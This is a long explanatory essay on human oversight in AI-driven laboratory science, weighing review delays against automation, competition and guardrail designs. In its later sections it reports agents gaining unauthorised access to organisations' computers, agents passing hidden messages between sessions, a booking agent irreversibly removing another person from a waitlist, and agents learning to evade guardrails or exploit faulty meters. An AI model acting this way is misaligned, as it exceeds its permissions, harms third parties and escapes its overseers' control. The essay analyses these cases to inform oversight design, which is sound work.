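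Even helpful human changes can mislead the system if nobody records them. When Robin's laboratory replaced the photoreceptor fragments with beads, it still measured phagocytosis, but of a different material. A drug might help cells take up one and not the other. If such a change went unrecorded, a Scientist AI could update its theories as if the bead results came from photoreceptor fragments.

People can also catch mistakes in the analysis. Robin's software calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, but a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, a newsletter account of the project, gives 1.89-fold for the software and the same human figure. All these figures suggest that the drug had an effect, but 7.5-fold is more than four times the human estimate. A system that entered it as a plain measurement could draw much too strong a conclusion. Robin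 can run ten separate analyses and combine them, which reduces random variation but cannot correct an error that all ten share.

An unexpected result is most useful when someone is free to follow it up. Krenn and colleagues learned new physics because they studied why Melvin's designs worked. Under the fixed procedure in the GPT-5 study, the model kept searching for new reactions and could not focus on refining the best ones. OpenAI expects that a better balance between the two would have produced larger gains. A scientist with more freedom might have stopped to improve the RecA reaction, but that would have made it harder to tell which ideas came from the model.

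### A safeguard or a formality?

When people run the experiments, they have a simple form of control, because a proposal has no effect until somebody acts on it. In an automated laboratory, a supervisor has to notice a problem and step in before the machines finish. A colleague who orders the materials or prepares the cells may also question an experiment that the first reviewer approved, and the physical work gives people time to reconsider.

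These advantages depend on people understanding enough to object. A technician given one step of a procedure may know less about its purpose than the reviewer does. A laboratory may also get used to running whatever is at the top of the list, particularly after a series of successes. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, an opinion article, argues that keeping people present is less of a difficulty than keeping them meaningfully engaged with AI systems that are increasingly hard to understand. People can also be essential to an experiment without controlling it. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes AI agents that conduct studies with human participants, with one agent coordinating the research from beginning to end.

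In the projects with Melvin, Co-Scientist, Robin and GPT-5, people most clearly influenced the research before the software proposed anything. They chose the physical property, disease or procedure to investigate, and their choice of tools and materials limited what could go wrong. There is much weaker evidence that they were a strong check on individual proposals. In the GPT-5 study, they were not supposed to act as a check, except by postponing reactions when they lacked reagents.

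For a stronger check, a laboratory could have reviewers write down their own assessments before they see the AI's ranking, and have one person select the experiments and another approve them. It could also reserve some time for experiments that people devise themselves, which might test a theory the AI had missed. Peltz's two drugs failed, but including them gave him something to compare the AI's choices with.

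## How much slower is a loop with people in it than an automated laboratory?

People slow the loop down when they plan, review and carry out experiments, but some delays would remain without them. If cells take five days to grow, the experiment takes at least five days whether a person or a robot fills the dishes. The time automation saves therefore depends on how much of each cycle is human work.

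Throughput is the number of experiments a laboratory completes per day:

throughput = experiments in parallel / cycle time

The cycle time runs from the start of planning to the arrival of the results. The learning rate also takes account of how much each experiment teaches:

learning rate = throughput × information per experiment

A laboratory that runs 28 experiments in a 14-day cycle averages 2 a day. If each yields 0.1 bits on average, the total is 0.2 bits a day. In principle, people could make up for running fewer experiments by running more informative ones.

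### Where the days go

Suppose testing a drug on cells takes 14 days: 3 for planning, 1 for review, 5 for hands-on work and 5 for waiting while the cells grow. Software and robots could shorten every stage except the wait for the cells to grow.

| Arrangement | Planning | Review | Hands-on work | Waiting | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 1 |
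| AI plans instantly | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 1.27 |
| Robots also do most of the hands-on work | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Nobody reviews the plan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2.33 |
| Only the waiting remains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.8 |

Instant planning alone makes the loop only 1.27 times as fast. Also removing the review and cutting the hands-on work to one day makes it 2.33 times as fast. The time the cells take to grow limits the speed-up to 2.8 times, whatever else the laboratory automates.

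Manual work adds far more time here than review does. Once robots do most of the handling, a one-day review lengthens the cycle from 6 days to 7 (17%). A laboratory could keep the human review and still be twice as fast as one where people do everything.

Cloud laboratories make this division of work possible. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a cloud laboratory as an automated laboratory that people run remotely through software. Such a laboratory carries out a human operator's instructions, whereas a robot scientist also generates the hypotheses and designs the experiments, as *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* explains. A cloud laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University has more than 80 major instruments in 60,000 square feet of robotic laboratory space, according to *The convergent laboratory* (2026). Bengio's group described people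 performing the experiments themselves, so sending approved experiments to a cloud laboratory would be a variant of their plan. The approval step would remain, but there would no longer be a colleague preparing the cells who might question the experiment.

Developers would also retrain the Scientist AI on each batch of results, which could take weeks for a large model. If retraining took 14 days, the human cycle would last 28 days and the fully automated one 20, so automation would make the cycle 1.4 times as fast instead of 2.33 times.

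### Running many experiments at once

Waiting limits how short each cycle can be, but not how many experiments a laboratory can run in it. If robots could handle ten times as many dishes per batch as people, and each cycle took 6 days instead of 14, throughput would rise about 23-fold.

The learning rate would usually rise by less, because researchers have to choose all the experiments in a batch before they see any of the results. Suppose they want to find the lowest of 1,024 doses that kills a cell culture, and they know that the highest one does. If they test one dose at a time, each result can halve the range, so they need ten tests in ten cycles. If they test 31 doses at once, they can divide the range into 32 parts, then test 31 more to divide the part that contains the answer into 32. This takes 62 tests but only two cycles.

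A robot testing one dose at a time would need 60 days, while people testing 31 at a time would need 28. Each of the people's tests would yield only about a sixth as much information, but they would learn about twice as fast. A robot using the same batches would finish in 12 days, so people would again take 2.33 times as long.

For some questions, choosing all the experiments in advance works as well as choosing them one at a time. Eberhardt and colleagues showed that five experiments would be enough for 20 variables. Those five follow a fixed plan based on binary numbers, so a laboratory with enough equipment could run them all in one cycle.

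Laboratories can also start a new batch while the previous one is growing. If separate teams plan, review and carry out the experiments, the people in the example could start a batch every five days, because the hands-on work takes that long. Robots could start one every day. They would then run five times as many batches, although both laboratories would be planning new batches without the latest results.

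### Robot scientists and their results

Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes an early test of automated experiment selection, in which a robot had to rediscover what eight yeast genes do by growing strains that each lacked one of them. It could add any one or two of nine nutrients to each strain, which made 360 possible experiments. The robot could run four every 48 hours, including about six hours of preparation and at least 24 hours of growth. Running all 360 would have taken more than 180 days. Simulations suggested that well-chosen experiments would identify most of the genes' functions in five rounds, or ten days.

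*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that choosing experiments in this way cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The most expensive nutrient cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest, so part of the saving over random choice probably came from avoiding expensive nutrients.

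People could choose experiments as well as the robot did. Craven (2009), in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, quotes the finding that the best of nine graduate computer scientists and biologists needed about as many rounds as the robot, with no significant difference between them. People also carried the test plates to and from the incubator, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Robot scientist outperforms humans in lab* (2004). The study shows how much good choices can save, but it doesn't show that removing people from the loop saved time.

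The group's next robot, Adam, automated the handling too. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, each typically lasting four days. At full speed, about 4,000 would be under way at once. People only had to supply yeast strains and consumables.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about which genes produce 13 enzymes and confirmed 12. The researchers verified three of these by hand and found published evidence for another six. Adam also reached one wrong conclusion, because its model of yeast metabolism left out a form of regulation that could explain the same result. More experiments of the same kind would not have corrected that error. Adam made about 6.7 million growth measurements, according to Craven, but 20 yes-or-no answers contain at most 20 bits of information about the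 genes, so counting measurements can greatly exaggerate how much a laboratory has learned.

In *A mobile robotic chemist*, Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020) had a robot move around a laboratory doing a researcher's job. The robot varied ten quantities to look for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. In eight days it ran 688 experiments without supervision, or 86 a day, and found mixtures six times as active as those it started with. This doesn't show how long people would have taken to find equally active mixtures.

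### A-Lab and the cost of checking

A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, mixes powders, heats them and uses X-rays to identify what has formed. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day, and made 36 of its 57 target materials. Models trained on published syntheses proposed the successful recipes for 30 of the 36. Only the other six came from learning from A-Lab's own results, which also improved the yield of three others.

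These are corrected figures. The original article reported 41 new materials from 58 targets, and the group made two more with human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 and argued that none was new. In their view, about two thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal, whereas the predictions gave each element its own position. They concluded that software could not yet analyse this kind of X-ray data reliably.

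In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data and reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, which confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. Chemistry World reports that Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the laboratory, had already accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

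A-Lab's 17 days covered making and measuring the samples. Months after publication, chemists were still arguing about what the samples were. A Scientist AI that had treated A-Lab's first conclusions as direct observations would soon have accepted some false claims as fact. The cycle time should therefore include the time people spend checking results.

### Self-driving laboratories today

Researchers now usually call closed-loop laboratories self-driving laboratories. A common measure of their performance is the acceleration factor, which *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) defines as follows:

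acceleration factor = experiments needed with random sampling / experiments needed with the chosen method

An acceleration factor compares how efficiently two methods reach the same result. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) found published factors from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The highest came from a search for metal films in which four settings could be adjusted.

The acceleration factor is based on the number of experiments, not the time they take, so a person who carried out the software's suggestions by hand would achieve the same factor as a robot if both were equally accurate. The median of 6 is therefore evidence that choosing experiments carefully helps, whether or not people are in the loop.

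Flow chemistry, in which chemicals react while moving through narrow channels, is a clearer example of faster measurement. Earlier systems waited for each reaction to settle before measuring it, which took 20 to 30 minutes for a ten-minute reaction, according to AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs*. A newer system varies the conditions continuously and takes a reading every half second. NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) reports that it collects at least ten times as much data as earlier techniques. Labcompare's *Study* makes clear that the comparison is with other self-driving laboratories over the same period, so it measures an improvement in robots, not how much people slow the work.

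OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran one of the largest recent projects, which Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and robots in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory tested them. In six months the robots tested about 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, or roughly 200 a day. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 in a study by another group.

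People still prepared, loaded and unloaded reagents, tested some of the liquids by hand, and wrote all the instructions that controlled the robots. Halfway through, they improved the DNA and the cell extract in the mixtures. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the study that set the previous record. The results improved sharply in the next round, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

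The slow pace of the rounds is more surprising than the number of mixtures. The reactions usually took 20 hours, but the project ran six rounds in six months, or one a month. Even the last three took two months in total, or about 20 days each. The robots gave the project very high throughput, but new results to learn from arrived no more often than they would for the people in the 14-day example.

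*The convergent laboratory* describes a larger time saving, in which a catalyst search took 5 weeks instead of an estimated 60 with conventional experiments. The system built human expertise into the learning process. The saving came from both automation and better choices, so the twelvefold difference does not measure the delay caused by keeping people in the loop.

| System | Experiments and time | Compared with | Human work that remained |
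|---|---|---|---|
| Robot scientist, 2004 | 4 every 2 days, for 5 rounds | Random choice, cheapest choice and nine graduates | Carrying plates |
| Adam | Up to 1,000 started a day | Manual checks and published evidence, for accuracy only | Supplying strains and consumables |
| Mobile chemist | 688 in 8 days | Its starting mixtures | None during the search |
| A-Lab | 353 in 17 days | Its list of targets | Analysing the results again by hand |
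| GPT-5 with Ginkgo | About 36,000 in 6 months | Another group's published result | Reagents, robot instructions and improvements to materials |

None of these comparisons is between an automated loop and the same loop with people in it. The Ginkgo project tested several hundred times as many reactions per round as the human-run cloning project with GPT-5, in which scientists tested 44 reactions in five rounds. But the tasks were different, and most of the gap comes from how many reactions fit on a robot's plates. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) warns against direct ratios between unequal workloads and recommends reporting how long each batch takes, how many devices run in parallel, and how much is lost to failures and retries.

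### What limits each field

A review of fixed length matters most where experiments are fast. If it holds up every cycle, it makes the loop slower by this factor:

slowdown = 1 + review time / cycle time without review

A one-day review of every experiment would make the loop take 49 times as long for a 30-minute reaction, 1.17 times as long for the 6-day cell experiment, and 1.003 times as long for a clinical trial that follows patients for a year.

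*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) points out that in mathematics and programming, a computer can often check a candidate as soon as another program produces it, using almost no resources. If the check took one second and a person took 15 minutes to approve each candidate, approval would make the search about 900 times slower. Few people would want such approval, since the candidates do nothing in the physical world.

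Other software experiments are much slower. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes an AI system that runs experiments on large recommender systems, which choose what to show users. Training takes days however an experiment is launched. The AI system reduces researchers' active work on each idea from hours or days to minutes, with one human checkpoint for choosing the idea and another for reviewing the code. It can skip these checkpoints, but then it may spend days training on weak ideas. Its developers prefer that mode only for low-risk ideas and after the system has developed a mature set of working methods. Here, a few minutes of human judgement may save more time than they take.

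In chemistry, manual handling often limits how fast experiments can be done. *Infrastructure First* (2026) says that a person usually runs a few experiments a day, and that organic chemists rarely exceed about ten reactions. It cites an automated system that can make up to 6,048 thin films a day. Making a film is much simpler than a typical synthesis, so the gap overstates how much faster a robot would be at the same task. Still, manual labour clearly slows research most when the work is repetitive and the reactions are short.

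Automation shortens each cycle less in cell biology because, as Google DeepMind notes, it cannot speed up the growth of cells. Robots can still fill more dishes, which helps researchers compare thousands of conditions but helps much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

Clinical trials are the extreme case. Suppose a trial follows patients for a year after a month of review. Removing the review would shorten the cycle by only about 8%, and the trial would still need doctors and consenting patients. A Scientist AI that proposed a drug trial would have to wait about as long for the result as any other researcher.

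### When better choices make up for fewer experiments

A human-run loop can run fewer experiments than an automated one and still keep up if each experiment is proportionally more informative. At the median acceleration factor of 6, people who chose their experiments well could match a robot that ran six times as many at random. But a company that can afford the robot can also use the software, and the human-run loop loses this advantage if both loops use the same generator.

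People may still contribute knowledge that the software lacks, as they did in the catalyst search. Choosing experiments carefully also helps most when few can be run. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* found that the advantage of careful choice over random sampling matters most early in a search and then shrinks, because random sampling keeps making progress. Poor choices therefore do more harm in a laboratory that depends on human labour than in one that can run thousands of cheap tests.

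Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, ran simulations for the British research agency ARIA in which language models had to find the best combination of 40 ingredients. Each experiment after the first 15 reduced a model's score. When the models could write their own analysis programs, Google's Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used about 35. A chemist who can run ten experiments a day would need about 16 days for Gemini's search and three and a half for GPT-5.4's. A robot that ran 200 a day could finish either search in a day, so the laboratory would have little reason to prefer the model that used fewer experiments.

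The slowdown also depends on the kind of question. The Ginkgo project was looking for the best of a vast number of mixtures, where each extra test has some chance of finding a better one. The Scientist AI's generator would look for experiments that distinguish between theories, and a few decisive ones may be enough. If people can run all of them, a robot's extra throughput would go unused, and the human-run loop would be slower only by the ratio of the cycle times, which is at most 2.8 in the cell example. Noisy measurements would weaken this argument, because even a decisive experiment may need dozens of repetitions.

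### When review becomes the limit

Faster planning does not produce faster discoveries if proposals are already waiting to be tested. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) argues that AI agents can now automate much of research apart from the physical experiment. Self-driving laboratories shorten the wait for experiments, but people still decide whether a proposed design is feasible, useful and informative. The paper proposes letting the agent make that decision too.

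In a laboratory without robots, that decision need not delay the work. At 15 minutes per proposal, one reviewer can just keep up with three chemists who each run ten reactions a day. Reviewing the Ginkgo project's 200 mixtures a day would take about 50 hours of work daily, which would require more than six reviewers.

Reviewing whole plates instead would take about 48 minutes a day, since the project averaged just over three plates a day. Spending a full day reviewing each round would have added six days to the six-month project, or about 3%. So even a very large automated project can include human review without taking much longer, as long as people don't need to approve every experiment separately.

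A person reviewing a plan for thousands of mixtures scrutinizes each one less closely and may miss a dangerous one. Smith and colleagues relied partly on software that checked every design against rules about reagents, volumes and layout. Only two of the 480 plates that passed were fundamentally flawed, including one in which every mixture contained nothing but two sugars. Those mistakes wasted materials but were harmless. However, rules that ensure a robot can run an experiment may not detect a dangerous one.

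People can also approve limits in advance for a whole series of experiments. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that worked within limits set by people. It submitted measurements, interpreted the results, flagged failed experiments and ranked a set of oxidants, which are chemicals that take electrons from other chemicals. Review then takes no time during the series, but the agent chooses the individual experiments, so this arrangement gives up much of the human choice in Bengio's plan.

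Review can also become the bottleneck after an experiment, when somebody has to work out what the result means. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on a system that writes mathematical proofs, has warned that AI may produce breakthroughs faster than people can review them. The dispute over A-Lab suggests that laboratories could face the same problem, even with a few dozen results.

The most direct test would use the same selection method on the same question twice, once with people reviewing and running the experiments and once without them. It would record the days, hours of human work and errors until both loops reached the same level of confidence. None of the studies of automated laboratories described here did this. In the cloning project, people and a robot carried out the same two procedures, but the comparison was of the number of colonies, not the time. *Making Self-Driving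 Laboratories Auditable* proposes switching off automatic safety checks, in simulation or in a controlled test set-up, to measure how much they reduce throughput. A similar experiment with human reviewers would show how much of the delay comes from the reviewers' decisions and how much from the manual work.

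## Will competition push people out of the loop?

If the first company to finish takes most of the reward, even a small delay can lead companies to remove people from the experimental process. Two companies might each need 20 rounds of experiments to find a drug. If one has a person review every plan and takes seven days a round, while the other skips the review and takes six, they would need 140 and 120 days on average. If chance setbacks give each total a standard deviation of 30 days, the company with the reviewer still wins about a third of the time. Its managers may worry more about losing the race than about an accident that the reviewer might have prevented.

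### Gwern's argument

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this pressure applies to almost every use of AI. In the essay's terms, a tool AI only supplies information for people to act on, while an agent AI acts on its own. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. Gwern expects agents to replace tools because agents act faster and learn better.

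The claim about speed relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process gains when one step gets faster. For a human step, it gives:

largest possible speed-up = 1 / (1 − human share of the time)

If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to decide, removing that person can at most double its speed; if the person accounts for 10%, the gain is at most 11%. But the human share grows whenever another step gets faster, so a review that takes up little of the cycle today may take up most of it once better computers have shortened the experiment. Gwern concludes that companies may eventually replace the person with an AI that is faster but worse in other ways.

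People may also stop adding accuracy. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mainly chose among the program's suggestions, and by Gwern's account, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games from about 2007. But chess has a fixed goal, so a person can contribute only better moves. The people running a laboratory also have to decide which risks are acceptable, and a better prediction doesn't settle that.

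Gwern's claim about learning starts from the idea that an agent can always choose not to act, so it should be able to do anything a tool can do, and sometimes more. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and plans far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

An agent has a practical advantage because it can choose what to learn from. On some simple problems, a learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε to reach an error of ε if the examples arrive at random, but only to log(1/ε) if it can choose them. The search for the lowest lethal dose needed ten tests when each one halved the range, but would need roughly 1,000 at random doses. Gwern extends the argument to choices about computation, such as which parts of an input to examine, how long to work on a question and how to design the network itself.

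### What the human-run loop answers

The human-run loop already has most of the advantage of choosing data. The experiment generator picks the ten doses, and a person who tests them gets as much information as a robot would. Gwern also warns that records of skilled people's routine work leave out the worst mistakes, so a model trained on them may fail badly in unfamiliar situations. A generator that looks for informative experiments would tend to propose tests in those gaps, if the system's uncertainty estimates are accurate there.

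Choices about computation need not involve goals in the world either. A network can learn which parts of a question to attend to by reducing its prediction error. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues consider using reinforcement learning to tune the settings of a training run, and argue that this would not create real-world agency because the data would stay fixed and the process would run entirely on the computer. Gwern counts all such choices as actions, so many of the essay's examples show that flexible computation is useful but not that a scientific AI needs goals.

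Gwern's argument does apply to systems that learn from rewards for useful results, a kind of learning that consequence-invariant training forbids. Today's leading models give some support to both sides. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), attributes their encyclopedic knowledge to imitating human data, and their skill at reasoning and using tools to reinforcement learning. Prediction from fixed data can evidently teach a great deal, but companies have found reinforcement learning worth paying for.

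The human-run loop has no comparable answer to the claim about speed, because a competitor can use the same generator and add robots.

An honest tool might even recommend that people turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, points out that the best plan for reaching a goal makes the most effective use of the available resources, including the AI itself. If a laboratory asked which of two plans was more likely to produce a drug by June, the Predictor might well give the higher probability to the plan that connected it to the robots. That answer could be accurate and involve no wish for power, and a manager with a deadline could still act on it.

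### Competition between companies and countries

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues attributed competitive pressure partly to the economic value of human-level AI. They cite an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that its net present value would be about 10 quadrillion US dollars, far more than anyone has invested so far. Governments also want military and economic advantages over their rivals. They add that developers may sincerely underestimate the risks because people tend to believe what suits their interests. They compare the situation with the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which two governments risked a nuclear war that neither wanted.

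They think this competition favours systems that are more autonomous as well as more capable. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives a more everyday reason: customers want agents, and companies can make money by selling them.

Persuading individual executives may not help much. Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio has spoken to leaders at the major AI companies and that many share his concerns. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they have to stay at the frontier to do any good. Bengio called their behaviour "locally rational" in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A company that held back a dangerous model would drop out of the race and lose its influence.

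These arguments concern the race to build the most powerful AI. Many laboratories face weaker pressure, because their rivals work on different questions or a week's delay does them little harm.

### How a Scientist AI becomes an agent

A company that already has a Predictor would need very little extra code to remove people from the loop. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn the system into an agent, deliberately or by accident. In a laboratory, the program could work like this:

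1. Give the Predictor a goal, a record of the results so far and a list of possible experiments.
2. Ask how likely each experiment is to lead to the goal.
3. Have the robots run the one with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the record and repeat.

The Predictor needs no memory of its own because the record serves as one. It also needs no retraining, because a user can include the latest result in the next question within seconds. The rule that new results must wait for a later training run doesn't prevent this, since it applies only to how developers train the Predictor. The system as a whole could pursue the goal for months even if every answer were honest.

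The 2025 paper proposes to prevent such uses with guardrails, security around the system, and laws. The guardrails work only while the operator leaves them on. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could simply remove them. A less extreme operator might remove them because they blocked too many experiments.

### When the experiments are code

People are easiest to remove from research on AI itself. The experiments are programs, so nobody has to prepare cells or load a furnace, and no colleague gets a chance to question the plan while handling the materials. "Humans run the experiment" may mean only that somebody presses a key. Approval is then the only human step left, and it takes up a growing share of the cycle as computers get faster.

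Bengio's group also wants to use the Scientist AI in this field. The 2025 paper proposes that it help human scientists find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, partly by designing experiments, since an untrusted agent might sabotage such work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that AI systems may soon write code too complicated for people to read fully, and that policymakers should give much more attention to AI research done by AI. If people can't understand the code, keeping them in the loop offers little protection unless they have a trustworthy system to help them check it.

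Public money for the safer approach is still small compared with what the leading companies spend. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. The 80,000 Hours interviewer put the companies' combined spending on computing and training at hundreds of billions of dollars, about a thousand times as much. OpenAI's project with Ginkgo Bioworks has already shown that a frontier company can connect its model to a large robotic laboratory.

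### What keeps people in

Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but writes that "the pressure will always be there". How long people stay in the loop depends on why a laboratory needs them.

Cost protects human jobs only while robots are expensive. A robot that costs $1 million and lasts five years works out to $200,000 a year before maintenance. A laboratory that pays a technician $80,000 a year would need the robot to replace at least two and a half technicians, or to make up the difference by working faster.

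Unreliable results are a stronger reason to keep people in the loop. A-Lab ran for 17 days without waiting for anyone to approve each recipe, but people later had to reanalyse its X-ray data by hand. A company that has to repeat its work gains little from finishing first. But this reason also weakens as the software improves, as happened in chess.

Legal duties can last longer because they don't depend on whether people are better at the task. A drug company cannot skip patients' consent to save a month, however good its AI is. Liability works less directly, by giving a company a reason to keep a reviewer who prevents enough injuries. If the reviewer prevents very few, the company may prefer to buy insurance. Automation also means that one software fault could spoil or endanger every experiment in a network of laboratories at once.

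Recent accidents have strengthened the case for caution. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe agents that gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. In one case, staff had noticed unauthorised communication between agents weeks earlier but had not realised how serious it was.

In a more ordinary example, an Australian asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a place, and it removed the person at the front of the list. The user immediately asked it to undo the change, but it couldn't. Many experiments are just as hard to undo, so having a person read the log afterwards can't replace having someone approve the plan beforehand.

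Lu and Bengio propose several layers of control around agents, with human approval for some decisions. Bengio has not argued that people must approve everything, even after these accidents. Several of the proposed layers could also apply to an automated laboratory.

### Designs between full control and full automation

A person could approve a whole plate of experiments and let robots run it. The Predictor's training would stay the same, and nothing would happen in the laboratory without permission. The robots' software would need to reject any changes made after approval, because otherwise the laboratory might run an experiment that the person hadn't approved. However, people would lose the chance to notice a problem while preparing the materials.

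Bengio and colleagues accept that some narrow agents may be safe enough if they know little outside one field and can act only within it. Their examples include an agent that operates a drug-discovery robot. Developers could train it on limited data, or train it as a smaller network that copies part of what a larger, more general system does (distillation). The agent could adjust temperatures and concentrations all night, within limits that people set.

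This design lets agents have goals and relies on limiting their knowledge and affordances. An agent rewarded for a high yield might still learn to exploit a faulty meter. The 2025 paper warns that several narrow agents might also cooperate. Lu and Bengio describe an incident in which agents in separate test sessions left messages for one another in a shared software service. A laboratory would therefore have to isolate its ordering system and databases as well as its robots.

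In Lu and Bengio's design, the Predictor serves as a guardrail. An agent proposes an action, and the Predictor estimates its likely benefits and harms. Ordinary software then applies rules that people have set. It can allow the action, add restrictions, ask for a new plan, call a person or switch to a safe fallback. If a laboratory ran 200 experiments a day and the software referred 2% of them to a person, that person would have four to review, which would take about an hour at 15 minutes each.

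The person would never see a danger that the Predictor missed. Small risks can also add up. In their 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues have the guardrail limit how much each release can raise the odds of harm compared with doing nothing. Suppose the chance of a disaster starts at 1 in 10,000 and each of 1,000 approved releases raises the odds by 1%. If the increases compound, the chance ends up at about 68%. The paper says that a real system would need a way to relate each release to the total risk, perhaps with a risk budget, and leaves the details to future work.

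The fallback needs care too. The paper assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and calls for a separate analysis of cases where doing nothing carries a risk. For example, stopping a robot halfway through a reaction that needs constant cooling could cause the accident the guardrail was meant to prevent.

Bengio's group has given different accounts of how powerful the guardrail must be. The 2025 paper says that it must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail needs less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. He later agreed that building an equally capable monitor would roughly double the computing cost, a difference that would matter to a company in a race.

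Bengio's more ambitious plan would make the honest Predictor part of the agent itself. He named safe agents as an eventual aim when he introduced LawZero in 2025, and later explained the method in the 80,000 Hours interview. The system would estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use those estimates to choose what to do.

A simple version could fail because of the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves about ten in every 10,000 dangerous actions, an agent trained separately to get past it might learn to find those ten. Bengio proposes training the agent and the guardrail together in one network. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and training would stop the agent from optimising too hard where the guardrail is uncertain.

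Bengio says that the same kind of mathematics can then show that the agent is extremely unlikely to achieve a difficult, harmful goal of its own. The safety paper, which came out after the interview, does not prove this for agents. Bengio also expects such an agent to need about as much computing power as the best existing models, which LawZero cannot afford by itself.

| Design | Who chooses each experiment | Safety property that survives | Main weakness |
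|---|---|---|---|
| Approved batches | Generator, then a person | Nothing runs without permission | Less chance to notice problems during the work |
| Narrow agent | Agent, within set limits | Limited knowledge and actions | Cooperation between agents, or gaps in isolation |
| Predictor as guardrail | Agent, unless the guardrail objects | An independent estimate of harm | Missed dangers and accumulated risk |
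| Agent built from the Predictor | Agent | Honest predictions, if the method works | No published proof for the agent |

Approving batches keeps the most of the original human-run loop and, in a large laboratory, may take little extra time. The agent built from the Predictor keeps the least, since its safety would not depend on people choosing experiments. Bengio presents it as a response to the demand for agents. If it works, competition could push people out of the loop without bringing back the hidden goals his group fears, but LawZero would first have to show that it works.

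### Could policy make a slower loop affordable?

Bengio and colleagues argue that only global coordination can solve this kind of competition. A simple example shows why a company might need outside help to do what it already prefers. The numbers below are one company's profits, including the expected cost of accidents:

| | Rival keeps reviewers | Rival drops reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps reviewers | 10 | 6 |
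| Company drops reviewers | 12 | 8 |

The company earns 2 more by dropping its reviewers, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop their reviewers and each earns 8, although each would earn 10 if both kept them. A penalty of more than 2 for dropping reviewers or a subsidy of more than 2 for keeping them would change the decision. If inspectors caught only one offender in four, the penalty would have to exceed 8.

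Inspectors can count robots and read approval records, but a signature doesn't show that anyone thought about the experiment. A law that required approval of every test could produce thousands of quick signatures. It would probably be more useful to require careful approval of the most dangerous experiments and let people approve the rest in batches. Lu and Bengio similarly want people to set the risk thresholds and decide which actions need approval. Somebody would still have to stop companies from setting those thresholds too high.

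Another objection to national rules is that research will move abroad. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that governments hesitate to regulate because they fear giving other countries an advantage. He suggests a treaty whose members would develop advanced AI safely, refrain from using it to dominate others and share its benefits. His outline does not cover how members would check one another's laboratories. AI research experiments are particularly hard to monitor because their code can run in any data centre.

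Bengio's main answer is to make safe methods competitive. He expects that most companies would then adopt them, and governments could more easily regulate the rest. This is a stronger argument for a safe agent than for the human-run loop, which may remain slower even if everything else works. Governments could reduce that disadvantage by paying for reviewers or giving reviewed projects access to shared robotic laboratories, but they would have to continue this support for as long as the loop remained slower.

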